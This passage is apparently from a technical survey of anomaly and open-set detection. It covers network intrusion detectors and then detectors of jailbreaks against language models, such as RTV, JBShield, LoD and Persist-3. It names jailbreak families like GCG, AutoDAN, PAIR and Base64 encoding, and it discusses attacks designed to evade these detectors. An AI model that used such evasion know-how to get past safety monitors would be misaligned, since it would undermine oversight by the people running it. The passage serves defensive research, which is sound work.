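For computer A, *d*² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so the distance is 2.1. For computer B, *d*² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so the distance is 6.3. If normal activity follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, only 1% of normal hours have a distance above 3.03. A threshold at that value flags B but not A.

Computer B may be scanning the network, since a scan makes many connections and sends little data. But a new program that checks whether every printer is on would produce the same distance.

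Another common score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and is trained to rebuild the original from them. If it trains only on normal input, it learns to keep the information that varies in normal input and drop the rest. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the rebuilt version. In the office example, an autoencoder that can keep only one number would keep the overall level of activity, because the two features mostly rise and fall together. It would rebuild A's (2, 2) exactly but turn B's (2, −2) into (0, 0), an error of 8.

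The two scores can disagree. A computer ten standard deviations above average on both features has a Mahalanobis distance of 10.5, but this simple autoencoder would reconstruct its values exactly and give it an error of zero. Larger autoencoders can also reconstruct some abnormal inputs well.

### A density model on the KDD data

The Mahalanobis distance works best when normal inputs form a single cloud around their average. Network traffic is more likely to form many clouds, because web browsing, email and file transfers look different from one another. In *Parzen-Window Network Intrusion Detectors*, Yeung and Chow therefore estimated the density of normal traffic directly. They took 30,000 normal connections from the KDD Cup 1999 data, placed a small bell-shaped curve on each, and averaged the curves. The average is high where many normal connections lie close together and low where there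 are few.

To set the threshold, they scored another 30,000 normal connections and chose the value that 1% of them fell below. They used no attacks for either step. They then compared the results with those of the contest winner, which had trained on labeled attacks:

| | Density model | Contest winner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal connections flagged | 2.62% | 0.55% |
| Probes detected | 99.17% | 87.73% |
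| Denial of service detected | 96.71% | 97.69% |
| User-to-root detected | 93.57% | 26.32% |
| Remote-to-local detected | 31.17% | 10.27% |

(Averages over three training samples for the density model. The paper gives the share of normal connections accepted, from which the first row follows.)

The density model detected three times as many remote-to-local attacks as the winner, but it also flagged nearly five times as many normal connections. If one connection in 10,000 were a remote-to-local attack, the density model would raise about 840 false alarms for each one it detected, compared with about 535 for the winner. We would need the winner's detection rate at the same false positive rate to know whether the density model was better at recognizing these attacks.

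The user-to-root result is more impressive. The density model, which trained on no attacks, caught about 213 of the 228, while the winner caught 60. Here too, some of the advantage may come from the looser threshold.

Yeung and Chow also compared the two using the contest's penalties for errors, adjusted to count only the distinction between normal and hostile. The density model's average penalty was 0.2024 per record, and the winner's was 0.2263. But about 80% of the test records were attacks, so false alarms count far less in this comparison than they would on a real network.

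The threshold was meant to flag 1% of normal connections but flagged 2.62% in the test. This figure is an average over three training samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The normal traffic in the test data probably differed somewhat from that in the training data.

The method needs almost no training, and the defender can add new normal connections without starting again. However, it is slow in use because it compares every new connection with all 30,000 stored ones.

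### Sommer and Paxson's objections

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few network operators used them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that intrusion detection is unusually hard for machine learning.

They argue that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its training examples than things that don't. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary email. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of legitimate input, so it can work well only if those examples cover nearly everything legitimate.

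They also argued that an unusual event is often harmless. An operator who receives an alarm needs to know what happened and whether it matters, and can't learn either from a large distance from the average. Whether an event matters can also depend on local rules. For example, file sharing may be normal at a university but forbidden at a bank.

Normal traffic varies widely, even within a single network. The amount of data and the length of connections can change sharply over short periods without any attack. Averaging over hours makes traffic look more regular but can hide a short attack.

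Finally, mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in an application like book recommendation, where the customer ignores a bad suggestion. A false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

For anomaly detection, Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow task, understanding why an attack would affect the chosen features, and examining individual alarms to find out what the detector had learned. They did not conclude that the approach was useless.

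### Evidence and replies since 2010

Recent results support the complaint about normal variation. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested detectors that track how the programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. They raised many false alarms on a computer whose activities kept changing, and the researchers identified three causes:

- Rare activities that had already occurred in the training data. These caused about half the false alarms of two of the systems, Magic and Flash.
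- Activities that had never occurred before, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting.
- Changes in details such as file names, command options and network addresses. These caused most of the false alarms of a third system, Nodlink.

The rare activities are the most troublesome of these because the detectors had already seen them. More data would provide more examples of these activities, but they would still be rare, and a detector that treats rarity as suspicious would still tend to flag them.

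Normal behavior also changes over time. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* notes that a detector trained without attacks avoids the problem of outdated attack examples but is affected more by shifts in normal behavior. The paper proposes OWAD, a system that detects such shifts and helps the detector adapt with less manual labeling. The defender could also retrain the detector on recent traffic, but Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments*, note that the clean data this requires is difficult to obtain.

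Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues remain optimistic about anomaly detection. In *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (2022), they call it "particularly promising" because it does not rely on known attack patterns. They also argue that encryption, privacy concerns and the volume of modern traffic are making it less practical to inspect packet contents, as many signature-based systems do. Anomaly detectors can often use connection summaries instead, which remain available when the contents are encrypted. This advantage makes anomaly detection appealing, but it does not answer the objection that unusual traffic is often harmless.

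Sommer and Paxson advise choosing a narrow task, and one of their examples does this. Zeek, a network monitoring tool, can compare the text in a web request with what an application normally receives. Attacks that insert database commands or scripts into a form contain characters that are common in traffic as a whole but that few people have a reason to type into a field for a name or date.

*GESR* (2026) describes a detector trained only on benign traffic that ranks the computers on a network by how suspicious they are. Analysts can investigate only a few computers, so the main test is how many malicious ones the detector finds under a strict limit on false positives. This measure makes it easier to judge whether a detector would be useful. An analyst must still work out why a computer ranks highly.

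The objections are therefore strongest against a detector that must model all the traffic on a varied network. They are weaker where legitimate input is narrow and the defender can explain why attacks would fall outside it.

### An outlier detector compared with JBShield

Prompts to a chatbot vary at least as much as network traffic, so a detector that flagged unusual text would flag a lot of poems and computer code. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) presents RTV (Representation Trajectory Verification), a detector that uses only features reflecting a language model's tendency to refuse a request, rather than modeling the text itself.

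RTV builds these features from the refusal direction, which is the model's average activations over harmful requests minus its average over harmless ones. It is called the refusal direction because earlier research found that pushing the activations along it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. For each new prompt, RTV measures how closely the activations align with this direction at each of the last five tokens in three of the model's layers, which gives 15 numbers.

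Derya and Sunar computed these numbers for 100 harmless requests and 100 plainly worded harmful ones. RTV calculates a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from each group and uses the smaller distance as the prompt's score. Derya and Sunar set the threshold to flag about 5% of the two groups combined.

"Normal" input therefore includes openly harmful requests, and RTV lets most of them through. This is reasonable if the language model itself refuses them. RTV is designed to flag prompts that resemble neither harmless requests nor openly harmful ones. A jailbreak may produce such a prompt if it weakens the model's tendency to refuse without making the request look harmless.

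They compared RTV with JBShield (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which flags a prompt only if the activations show signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. To learn the signs of a jailbreak, JBShield needs 30 examples from each attack family, along with 30 harmless and 30 plain harmful prompts. In the comparison, it was also given each attack's family, which made it comparable to a specialist ensemble with a router that is always right.

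The comparison used nine published attacks on the language model Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | How it works | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | Jailbreaks written and shared by users | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | Adds an optimized suffix | 98% | 88% |
| SAA | Combines a template with optimization | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | Optimizes readable text | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | A language model writes and refines the prompt | 77% | 58% |
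| DrAttack | Disguises the request through its wording | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler | Disguises the request through its wording | 99% | 100% |
| Zulu | Translates the request into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 | Encodes the request | 97% | 100% |

On average, JBShield detected 95% of jailbreaks. RTV detected 90% without any examples of jailbreaks, which is a strong result for a normality model. But its failures were concentrated in a few families, and it missed 28% of AutoDAN prompts and 42% of PAIR prompts. Both attacks produce fluent text, and Derya and Sunar explain that these prompts give activations close to those of harmless requests. A normality model is unlikely to detect an attack that looks normal in the features it uses.

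Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only 50 prompts per attack. Its true detection rate on PAIR could plausibly be from 44% to 71%, so its disadvantage on PAIR is probably real, as is its larger disadvantage on AutoDAN. Its advantages of one to three percentage points on DrAttack, Puzzler, Zulu and Base64 could easily be due to chance.

The two detectors were also probably tested on different prompts. Derya and Sunar seem to have taken JBShield's figures from Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper, since they are identical to the figures published there for the same language model. Some of them, such as 97%, are also impossible with 50 prompts, where every detection rate is a multiple of 2%.

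The detectors also had different false positive rates. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the largest difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate on their calibration data, whereas RTV aimed for a false positive rate of 5%. In one test, RTV flagged seven of 100 harmless prompts and three of 100 plain harmful ones.

The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of mostly short English instructions, so the perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 are hard to interpret. RTV may have detected a conflict between the harmful request and the model's weakened tendency to refuse it, or it may only have detected that the text looked nothing like English instructions. Testing RTV on harmless questions in Zulu would help distinguish these explanations.

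### How much knowing the family helped

JBShield's advantage in this comparison would disappear in practice if it detected only the attack families it was calibrated on. Zhang and colleagues checked for this limitation on another language model, Mistral-7B, by calibrating JBShield on one family and testing it on another, which is close to a held-out-class test.

Accuracy stayed above 84% in most cases. For AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64, it stayed above 90% regardless of which family Zhang and colleagues used for calibration. The main exception was Puzzler, where accuracy was about 75% but the F1 score was below 0.2. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to false alarms.

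If these results carried over to Llama-3-8B, JBShield would detect AutoDAN better than RTV even without any AutoDAN examples. Examples of known jailbreaks may therefore help detect some unseen ones. However, Derya and Sunar did not test RTV on Mistral-7B, so there is no direct comparison.

JBShield may also be better than RTV at distinguishing unusual prompts from harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of 850 AutoDAN prompts with harmless content while keeping the form of a jailbreak. JBShield flagged about 7% of these prompts on Llama-3-8B but 81% on Mistral-7B. Derya and Sunar report no such test for RTV, which has no separate check for harmful content.

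Derya and Sunar also built an attack specifically against JBShield. It evaded JBShield, but RTV caught all 164 of the attack's prompts at a false positive rate of 5% and 81% at a rate of 1%. They report no results at 1% for the nine standard attacks. The JBShield attack does not count as an unseen class, because they designed RTV after studying how that attack changed the model's activations.

An attacker can also try to make an attack look normal to the detector. Derya and Sunar cite Bailey and colleagues, who used this approach to get past detectors that applied the Mahalanobis distance to raw activations. RTV's smaller set of features may be harder to imitate, but its resistance to this kind of attack is still unknown.

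### Other detectors that need no jailbreak examples

The same approach can work with reconstruction error. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LoD (Learning to Detect) for language models that also accept images. Attackers can jailbreak these models with altered pictures as well as text.

LoD first trains a simple classifier on each layer of the language model, using 100 pairs of safe and openly unsafe inputs, none of them jailbreaks. Each classifier estimates the probability that the model represents an input as unsafe. LoD keeps the layers whose classifiers are accurate and lists those classifiers' probabilities for each input. An autoencoder then learns to reconstruct the lists for 320 safe inputs, and LoD flags any input whose reconstruction error is too high.

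Liang and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually produced probabilities between those of safe and openly unsafe inputs. The attacks made the model represent the inputs as safer, but some signs of danger remained in its intermediate layers.

In tests on five attacks and three models, LoD's AUROC never fell below 0.9997. An older method, HiddenDetect, which compares activations with words that models use in refusals, varied much more. On the model Qwen2.5-VL, its AUROC ranged from 0.34, which is worse than guessing, to 0.92.

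LoD's AUROC of 0.9997 implies a high detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, but not necessarily at much lower ones. The area above its ROC curve is only 0.0003. If LoD had missed more than 3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, that area would be larger, so it must have detected at least 97% at that rate. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 70% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and no minimum above zero at 0.01%.

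Liang and colleagues also used a narrow set of safe training inputs, with questions from one collection about pictures and images from one image generator. LoD could therefore raise more false alarms on ordinary users' questions and photographs, as Fomin's classifiers did on unfamiliar business emails.

According to Derya and Sunar, the detector in *ALERT* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tracks refusal signals through a model's layers, but it amplifies differences inside the model instead of learning an outlier score, and it needs no calibration data. A defender who wanted a particular false positive rate would still need a sample of benign prompts to set the threshold.

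RTV and LoD use features that were chosen or trained with labeled harmful requests, so they are not pure normality models. The labeled data may explain much of their success, but it also ties them to a particular idea of harm. There is therefore no obvious reason for them to flag a prompt injection whose inserted instruction is harmless in itself.

### Why the choice of features matters

A normality model can detect only attacks that affect its features, so a defender may want to add more features, but doing so has a drawback.

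Suppose the features are independent and each has a variance of 1 on normal input. An attack shifts their averages by a total distance of 4 in a direction the defender does not know. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Mahalanobis distance detects the attack 87% of the time with two features, 58% with ten, and 11% with a hundred. Each additional feature adds random variation that makes the same shift harder to detect. If the defender knew the direction and measured only along it, the detection rate would be 95% for any number of features.

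Arnold Janssen proved a more general result in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (2000). A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data could have come from a given distribution. Its power is the probability that it rejects that distribution when the data came from a different one. Janssen showed that any such test has substantial power against only a limited number of kinds of departure. Against all others of similar size, its power is little higher than its false alarm rate. Choosing a test therefore also means choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which departures to look for.

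The theorem gives good reason to doubt that any normality model can be equally sensitive to every possible attack. RTV's 15 numbers, for example, make it most sensitive to attacks that affect refusal. However, the theorem concerns tests on samples of data and allows infinitely many kinds of departure, so it does not directly predict how a detector will score a single prompt.

### When normal data are not enough

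Collecting more normal data improves the model of what is normal, but may still not show where to set the threshold. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a method trained without abnormal inputs can approach the best possible performance as its training data grow, whatever the abnormal inputs turn out to be.

They proved that this is impossible in general if normal and abnormal inputs can overlap. Suppose two companies have identical normal traffic, including occasional large uploads, but attackers steal data through large uploads at only one of them. If the thefts are common and costly enough, the best detector for that company flags large uploads, while the best one for the other company ignores them. A method that learns only from normal traffic will produce the same detector for both companies, so it must do worse than the best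 detector at one of them.

Learning can fail even when normal and abnormal inputs never overlap, if the available detectors are too simple to follow the boundary of normal input. Fang and colleagues also found that learning succeeds under some conditions, such as when there are finitely many possible inputs, normal and abnormal ones never overlap, and the family of detectors can separate them in every possible way.

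These results concern guarantees against every kind of abnormal input that their assumptions allow. Real attackers use a much smaller range of inputs, so a detector can work well in practice without such a guarantee. But the defender then relies on an assumption about attacks, even if the training data contain no attacks.

### When known attacks make detection worse

Since some assumption is unavoidable, one option is to give the detector examples of known attacks. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared the detection rates of detectors trained with and without labeled anomalies, at a fixed false positive rate. The labeled anomalies improved detection of some unseen kinds of anomaly but made it worse for others.

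In the two-feature example, suppose all known attacks increase the first feature by 4 and leave the second unchanged. A detector trained to separate them from normal input will learn to use only the first feature. It will then score an unseen attack that increases only the second feature as normal.

| Detector | Known attack: first feature rises by 4 | Unseen attack: second feature rises by 4 |
|---|---|---|
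| Mahalanobis distance | 87% | 87% |
| Detector trained on the known attack | 95% | 1% |
| Both, each with half the false alarms | at least 92% | at least 81% |

(Total false positive rate at most 1%.)

Training on the known attack increases its detection rate by eight percentage points but leaves the unseen attack almost undetectable. If the unseen attack had also increased the first feature, the training would have helped detect both. This may have happened with JBShield on Mistral-7B, where calibration on one jailbreak family often worked for another.

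Running both detectors avoids the worst outcome here, with a small downside. But with a hundred features, the Mahalanobis distance would detect few of the unseen attacks even if it were allowed the full 1% false-alarm rate.

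## Testing whether an input fits none of the known classes

A normality model compares each input only with legitimate input. A defender who has sorted past attacks into classes can also look for attacks outside those classes by comparing each input with every class and treating it as new if it fits none of them.

An ordinary classifier cannot do this because it must choose one of the classes in its training data. Suppose the chatbot operator already knows that a prompt is a jailbreak and wants to know which kind. A neural network gives the prompt a raw score *s* for each of three classes: role-play, encoded text and optimized suffixes. Its last step, the softmax function, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

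probability of class *k* = exp(*s*ₖ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃))

A typical role-play prompt might score 6 for role-play, 2 for encoded text and 1 for suffixes, which the softmax converts to a 98% probability of role-play. A jailbreak spread over a whole conversation might match every class poorly and score 1, −3 and −4. The softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same for both inputs. The network would therefore label the new jailbreak as role-play, also with a probability of 98%.

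Open-set recognition is classification in which an input can also be labelled "none of the known classes". Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, define it as a task where the model returns a probability for each known class and a separate score for whether the input belongs to any of them.

### Thresholds on confidence

The simplest test is to reject an input if its highest class probability is below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the highest probability this way, but calls it misleading as a measure of confidence on its own. A network can assign a high probability to a wrong class, so the probability is more useful for ranking inputs than for judging any one of them.

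Vaze and colleagues found that this approach improves as the classifier gets better at classifying the known classes. They trained image classifiers on some of the classes in standard datasets and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for separating known from unknown classes. They then improved the training and applied the threshold to the highest raw score instead of the highest probability. In the example above, this would separate the two prompts, whose highest raw scores are 6 and 1. The improved classifier beat the best specialized methods on four of six benchmarks.

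Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier can be unsure which known class an input belongs to without the input being new. For example, a role-play prompt with a base64 request might score 6 for role-play, 6 for base64 and 1 for a third class. Neither technique would then get a probability above 50%, although the operator knows both. Photographs that show several known objects cause the same difficulty. When Li and colleagues tried to distinguish such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

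They also tested 14 image classifiers at thresholds that rejected 5% of known images. On average, methods based on the classifier's scores missed more than 60% of the images from unknown sources. This is compatible with the correlation Vaze and colleagues found, because a better classifier can rank unknown inputs more accurately and still miss most of them at a strict threshold.

### Separate outputs and distances from each class

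*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Each output learns to distinguish its own class from all the others, so all the outputs can be low at once. DOC rejects an input if every output is below its threshold. This is close to a specialist ensemble with the maximum rule, except that the specialists share most of one neural network.

Each class gets its own threshold, based on the probabilities that DOC gives to that class's training examples. If *σ* measures how far these probabilities typically fall short of 1, then

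threshold = the larger of 0.5 and 1 − 3*σ*

A class with *σ* = 0.05 gets a threshold of 0.85. If *σ* is 0.2, the formula gives 0.4, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed for images, measures the distance from each class instead. It uses the whole list of raw scores that a network gives an image. A photograph of a hammerhead shark tends to score fairly high for other sharks and for whales, and very low for baseballs. OpenMax works in four steps:

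1. Average the score lists of each class's correctly classified training images, which gives the class a center.
2. Fit a curve to the 20 largest distances between those images and the center, to estimate how unusual any given distance is.
3. For a new image, reduce the scores of the ten best-matching classes according to how unusual its distance from each center is, and give the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class.
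4. Apply the softmax to all the classes, and reject the image if "unknown" comes first or the highest probability is too low.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, mostly meaningless patterns built to make a network confident. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. Half the unfamiliar images were fooling images, so the gain does not measure only the detection of unknown classes. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax will probably accept an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another species of shark.

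Shu and colleagues compared the two methods on messages from 20 newsgroups. They trained on some of the newsgroups and tested on all of them. The scores below are F1 scores in percent, averaged over the known newsgroups and the answer "none of these":

| Newsgroups in training | OpenMax | DOC with every threshold at 0.5 | DOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| 10 of 20 | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
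| 15 of 20 | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

The stricter thresholds helped most when most of the newsgroups were unknown. OpenMax did much worse than DOC, but Shu and colleagues ran it with its default settings, which Bendale and Boult had chosen for images. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

Both methods depend on features that the network learned in order to tell the known classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so it gave the two similar features, and the Mahalanobis distance from the known classes detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

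Even when the network has learned useful features, the defender may not know which ones to use. Li and colleagues used images from the unknown source to select the most informative combinations of features. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a selection that worked for one unknown source made others harder to detect, and a real defender has no examples of the unknown source to guide the selection.

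### Artificial anomalies

A defender could also add an "anything else" class to the training data, but that class needs examples. Fan, Miller and colleagues generated them artificially in *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions* (2001). A learning algorithm draws boundaries only between the labels in its training data, so it draws none if all the data are normal. Placing artificial records just outside the known data makes the algorithm draw a boundary between the two.

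The method assumes that the training data are representative, so that a record which almost matches them but does not occur among them is probably abnormal. For every value of every feature, the algorithm does the following:

1. Subtract the number of records with that value from the number with the feature's most common value.
2. Draw that many records at random from the training data.
3. In each one, change the feature to a different value, other than the value being counted.
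4. Label the changed records "anomaly" and add them to the training data.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 connections are web traffic, 90 are email and 10 are telnet logins. The algorithm generates no artificial records for web traffic, 810 for email and 890 for telnet. One of the telnet records might be a web connection relabeled as telnet, with amounts of data that no telnet session in the training data has. The algorithm generates more artificial records for rarer values, and these records push the learner to draw tight boundaries where normal data are sparse.

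Fan and colleagues added as many artificial records to the KDD Cup 1999 data as there were real ones, then trained RIPPER, an ordinary rule-learning algorithm, on the result. In their first experiment, the real training data contained only normal connections, so all 22 types of attack in the test data were unseen. RIPPER detected some examples of 17 types (77%) and at least half the examples of 13 (59%). The paper's abstract gives over 77% as the share of unknown attack types with more than 50% detection, but that is the share detected at all.

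RIPPER caught 94% of denial-of-service records, 67% of remote-to-local, 47% of user-to-root and only 1.3% of probes. Yeung and Chow's density model, which also trained only on normal connections, caught 99% of the probes in the contest's test data. Probes were therefore recognizable from these features, and the artificial records had apparently left the boundary around normal connections too loose.

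Fan and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 2.02%, but they define it as the share of alarms that came from normal connections. About four fifths of the records were attacks, so RIPPER must have flagged roughly 8% of normal connections.

Fan and colleagues got better results in a second experiment, when they added real attacks to the training data. They divided the attacks into 13 small groups and added one group at a time, with new artificial records at each step. After each of 12 steps, they tested the attack types that were still missing. RIPPER labeled at least half the examples as anomalies in 92 of the 122 cases, many of which were repeated tests of the same type. The false positive rate dropped to around 1%.

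An "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble the inputs that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which look like cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Artificial records that differ from real ones in a single feature should therefore help most against attacks with an unusual value or combination of values.

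### A contrastive loss for network attacks

Contrastive learning trains a network to place similar inputs close together and different ones far apart. The usual version treats each known attack class as a separate group. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) changes this so that only benign traffic has to form a group.

Their method, CLAD, represents every network flow as a point on a sphere. The distance *d* between two points runs from 0 for the same point to 1 for opposite points. During training, the network tries to reduce the following loss for each benign flow:

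loss = average of *d*² to other benign flows + average of (1 − *d*)² to known attacks

The first term pulls benign flows together, and the second pushes known attacks to the other side of the sphere. Neither term pulls the attacks toward each other. CLAD scores a flow by its distance from the center of the benign group, so it is a normality model that also learns from known attacks. Ye, Chen and Zheng found that similar detectors could become worse at catching kinds of anomaly that were not in their training data.

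Wilkie and colleagues tested CLAD on Lycos2017, a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 data. They left two attacks out of the training data: Heartbleed, and SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web request. The table gives the false positive rate that each detector needed to catch 95% of the attack:

| Detector | Trained on known attacks | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
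| CLAD | Yes | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary neural classifier | Yes | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Siamese network (usual contrastive learning) | Yes | 32.6% | 0.7% |
| DAE-LR (autoencoder) | No | 0.1% | 34.4% |
| DUAD (autoencoder) | No | 1.9% | 21.9% |

CLAD was the only detector that did well on both SQL injection and Heartbleed. The ordinary classifier was nearly as good on SQL injection, probably because two other web attacks remained in its training data, but it was useless against Heartbleed. DAE-LR was better than CLAD on Heartbleed but much worse on SQL injection. Two held-out attacks from one dataset are too few to show how often CLAD would avoid both kinds of failure. Its false positive rate on Heartbleed would also be too high for many networks. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack of this kind, CLAD would raise more than 70 false alarms for each attack it caught.

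In a separate experiment with two other held-out attacks, the average distance from the benign center, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.004 for benign flows, 0.043 for the held-out attacks and 1.92 for known attacks. The held-out attacks were only slightly outside the benign group, and CLAD could detect them because most benign flows were so close together. Traffic from a legitimate new program might well be at a similar distance.

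Wilkie and colleagues also built an open-set version, CLOSR, which learns a separate group for each known class, including benign traffic. Its AUROC for separating the two held-out attacks from the known classes was 0.974. The best of the older methods, which combines an anomaly detector with an ordinary classifier, reached 0.801, while OpenMax reached 0.720 and DOC 0.570. All of them classified more than 99% of the known traffic correctly. The Siamese network was the most accurate on known classes, at 99.8%, but its AUROC for the held-out attacks was only 0.721. The close link Vaze and colleagues found in image classifiers, between accuracy on known classes and detection of unseen ones, therefore did not hold across these methods.

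### A p-value for each known source

The methods so far test one input at a time. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a series of jailbreak prompts comes from a source that the defender has not seen before. A source is one attack method used against one language model. The paper's detector, Persist-3, assumes that every prompt in the series is an attack.

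Persist-3 reads the language model's internal activations for each prompt and compresses them to at most 32 numbers. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the prompt and the center of each known source. Distances from different sources are not directly comparable, so Persist-3 converts each into a conformal p-value. This is roughly the share of the source's own prompts that are at least as far from its center as the new prompt. For *n* calibration prompts that Persist-3 did not use to find the center,

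*p* = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose each source has 99 calibration prompts. If 59 of a source's prompts are at least as far away as the new prompt, *p* = 60/100 = 0.6, and the new prompt is typical of that source. If none are, *p* = 0.01. When a prompt comes from a source, the chance that its p-value for that source is 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This holds for any distribution of distances, provided the calibration prompts and the new prompt come from the same distribution.

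If a prompt has p-values of 0.6 and 0.01 for two known sources, it fits the first source well and there is no reason to suspect a new one. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.01, the prompt fits neither source.

Raising an alarm whenever any single p-value is low would therefore flag known attacks as new. A prompt from the first source is usually far from the second, so it gets a low p-value there even though the defender knows the attack. With ten well-separated sources, almost every known attack would get low p-values for the other nine. Persist-3 has to find evidence against every known source before it raises an alarm.

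### From single prompts to an alarm

A low p-value can also occur by chance, so Persist-3 combines evidence from several prompts. It measures the evidence against a source as −ln *p*. A p-value of 0.6 gives 0.51, 0.02 gives 3.91 and 0.01 gives 4.61.

For each known source, Persist-3 averages this evidence over the last ten prompts. It then takes the smallest average, which belongs to the source that best explains the ten prompts together. If this minimum stays at or above a threshold for three consecutive prompts, Persist-3 raises an alarm. Each decision depends on the last 12 prompts, because three overlapping windows of ten cover 12 prompts.

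In tests on short series, the threshold was 2.386. Prompts from a known source produce average evidence of about 1 against that source. If the p-values behaved ideally, the average over ten such prompts would reach the threshold by chance in about one window in 2,000.

The order of these steps matters because averaging before taking the minimum requires a single source to explain the whole window. Suppose an attacker switches from one known source to another, and each prompt gets a p-value of 0.6 for its true source and 0.01 for the other. When the window holds five prompts from each, the average evidence against each source is (5 × 0.51 + 5 × 4.61) / 10 = 2.56, which is above the threshold although neither attack is new. One prompt earlier or later, the window holds six prompts from one source and four from the other, and the minimum is 2.15, which is below the threshold. The threshold is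 crossed only once, so requiring three crossings in a row prevents a false alarm.

On short series with real switches between known sources, Persist-3 raised its first alarm after the switch in 507 of 10,640 cases. All 507 came within the next 11 prompts, while the decision still depended partly on the old source.

Requiring several crossings also lets the defender lower the threshold without causing more false alarms. Qian and colleagues reset the threshold for each version of the rule, using only known sources. Persist-3 detected 20.7% of unseen sources with one crossing, 46.7% with three and 52.1% with four. The average delay was 7.8, 8.9 and 10.0 prompts, respectively. Qian and colleagues had chosen three crossings before this comparison.

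### Results on held-out jailbreak sources

The main experiment covered 11 attack methods, four language models and two collections of harmful requests. Qian and colleagues left out one attack method at a time and repeated the tests with different random splits of the data, which gave 330 configurations. Each series had 1,000 prompts, and the source changed after the first 500.

They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole series. For each prompt, SR-DKW takes the highest of the p-values, increases it slightly to allow for the limited calibration data, and updates a running total *R*:

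new *R* = (1 + old *R*) × (1 + *λ*(1 − 2*p*))

The constant *λ* is between 0 and 1. When *λ* is 1, a p-value of 0.01 nearly doubles the total, while a p-value of 0.6 reduces it by a fifth.

| Detector | Unseen sources detected | False alarms with one known source | False alarms when switching between known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW | 64.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% |

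The cumulative version did better on this test because weak evidence can add up over 500 prompts. When Qian and colleagues limited it to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%. However, its long memory also makes false alarms more likely on long series. In another test, they set the thresholds for a low false alarm rate and then lengthened the series. With 1,000 prompts from one known source, SR-DKW raised a false alarm in 14.8% of series and Persist-3 in 1.0%. A defender who uses SR-DKW must therefore calibrate it on series about as long as those it will monitor.

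The detection rates are uncertain because there were only 11 attack methods. The 95% confidence interval for Persist-3 runs from 33.5% to 62.7%. Qian and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory because they designed it after seeing earlier results on unseen sources. On short series, a new random split of the same data lowered detection from 46.7% to 41.4%.

### Distance from the nearest known source

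Persist-3 detected some attack methods far more often than others. To explain this, Qian and colleagues measured each method's nearest-source separation, which is the average evidence against the known source that explains it best, minus the threshold. Across the 11 methods, this separation had a 0.98 correlation with the detection rate.

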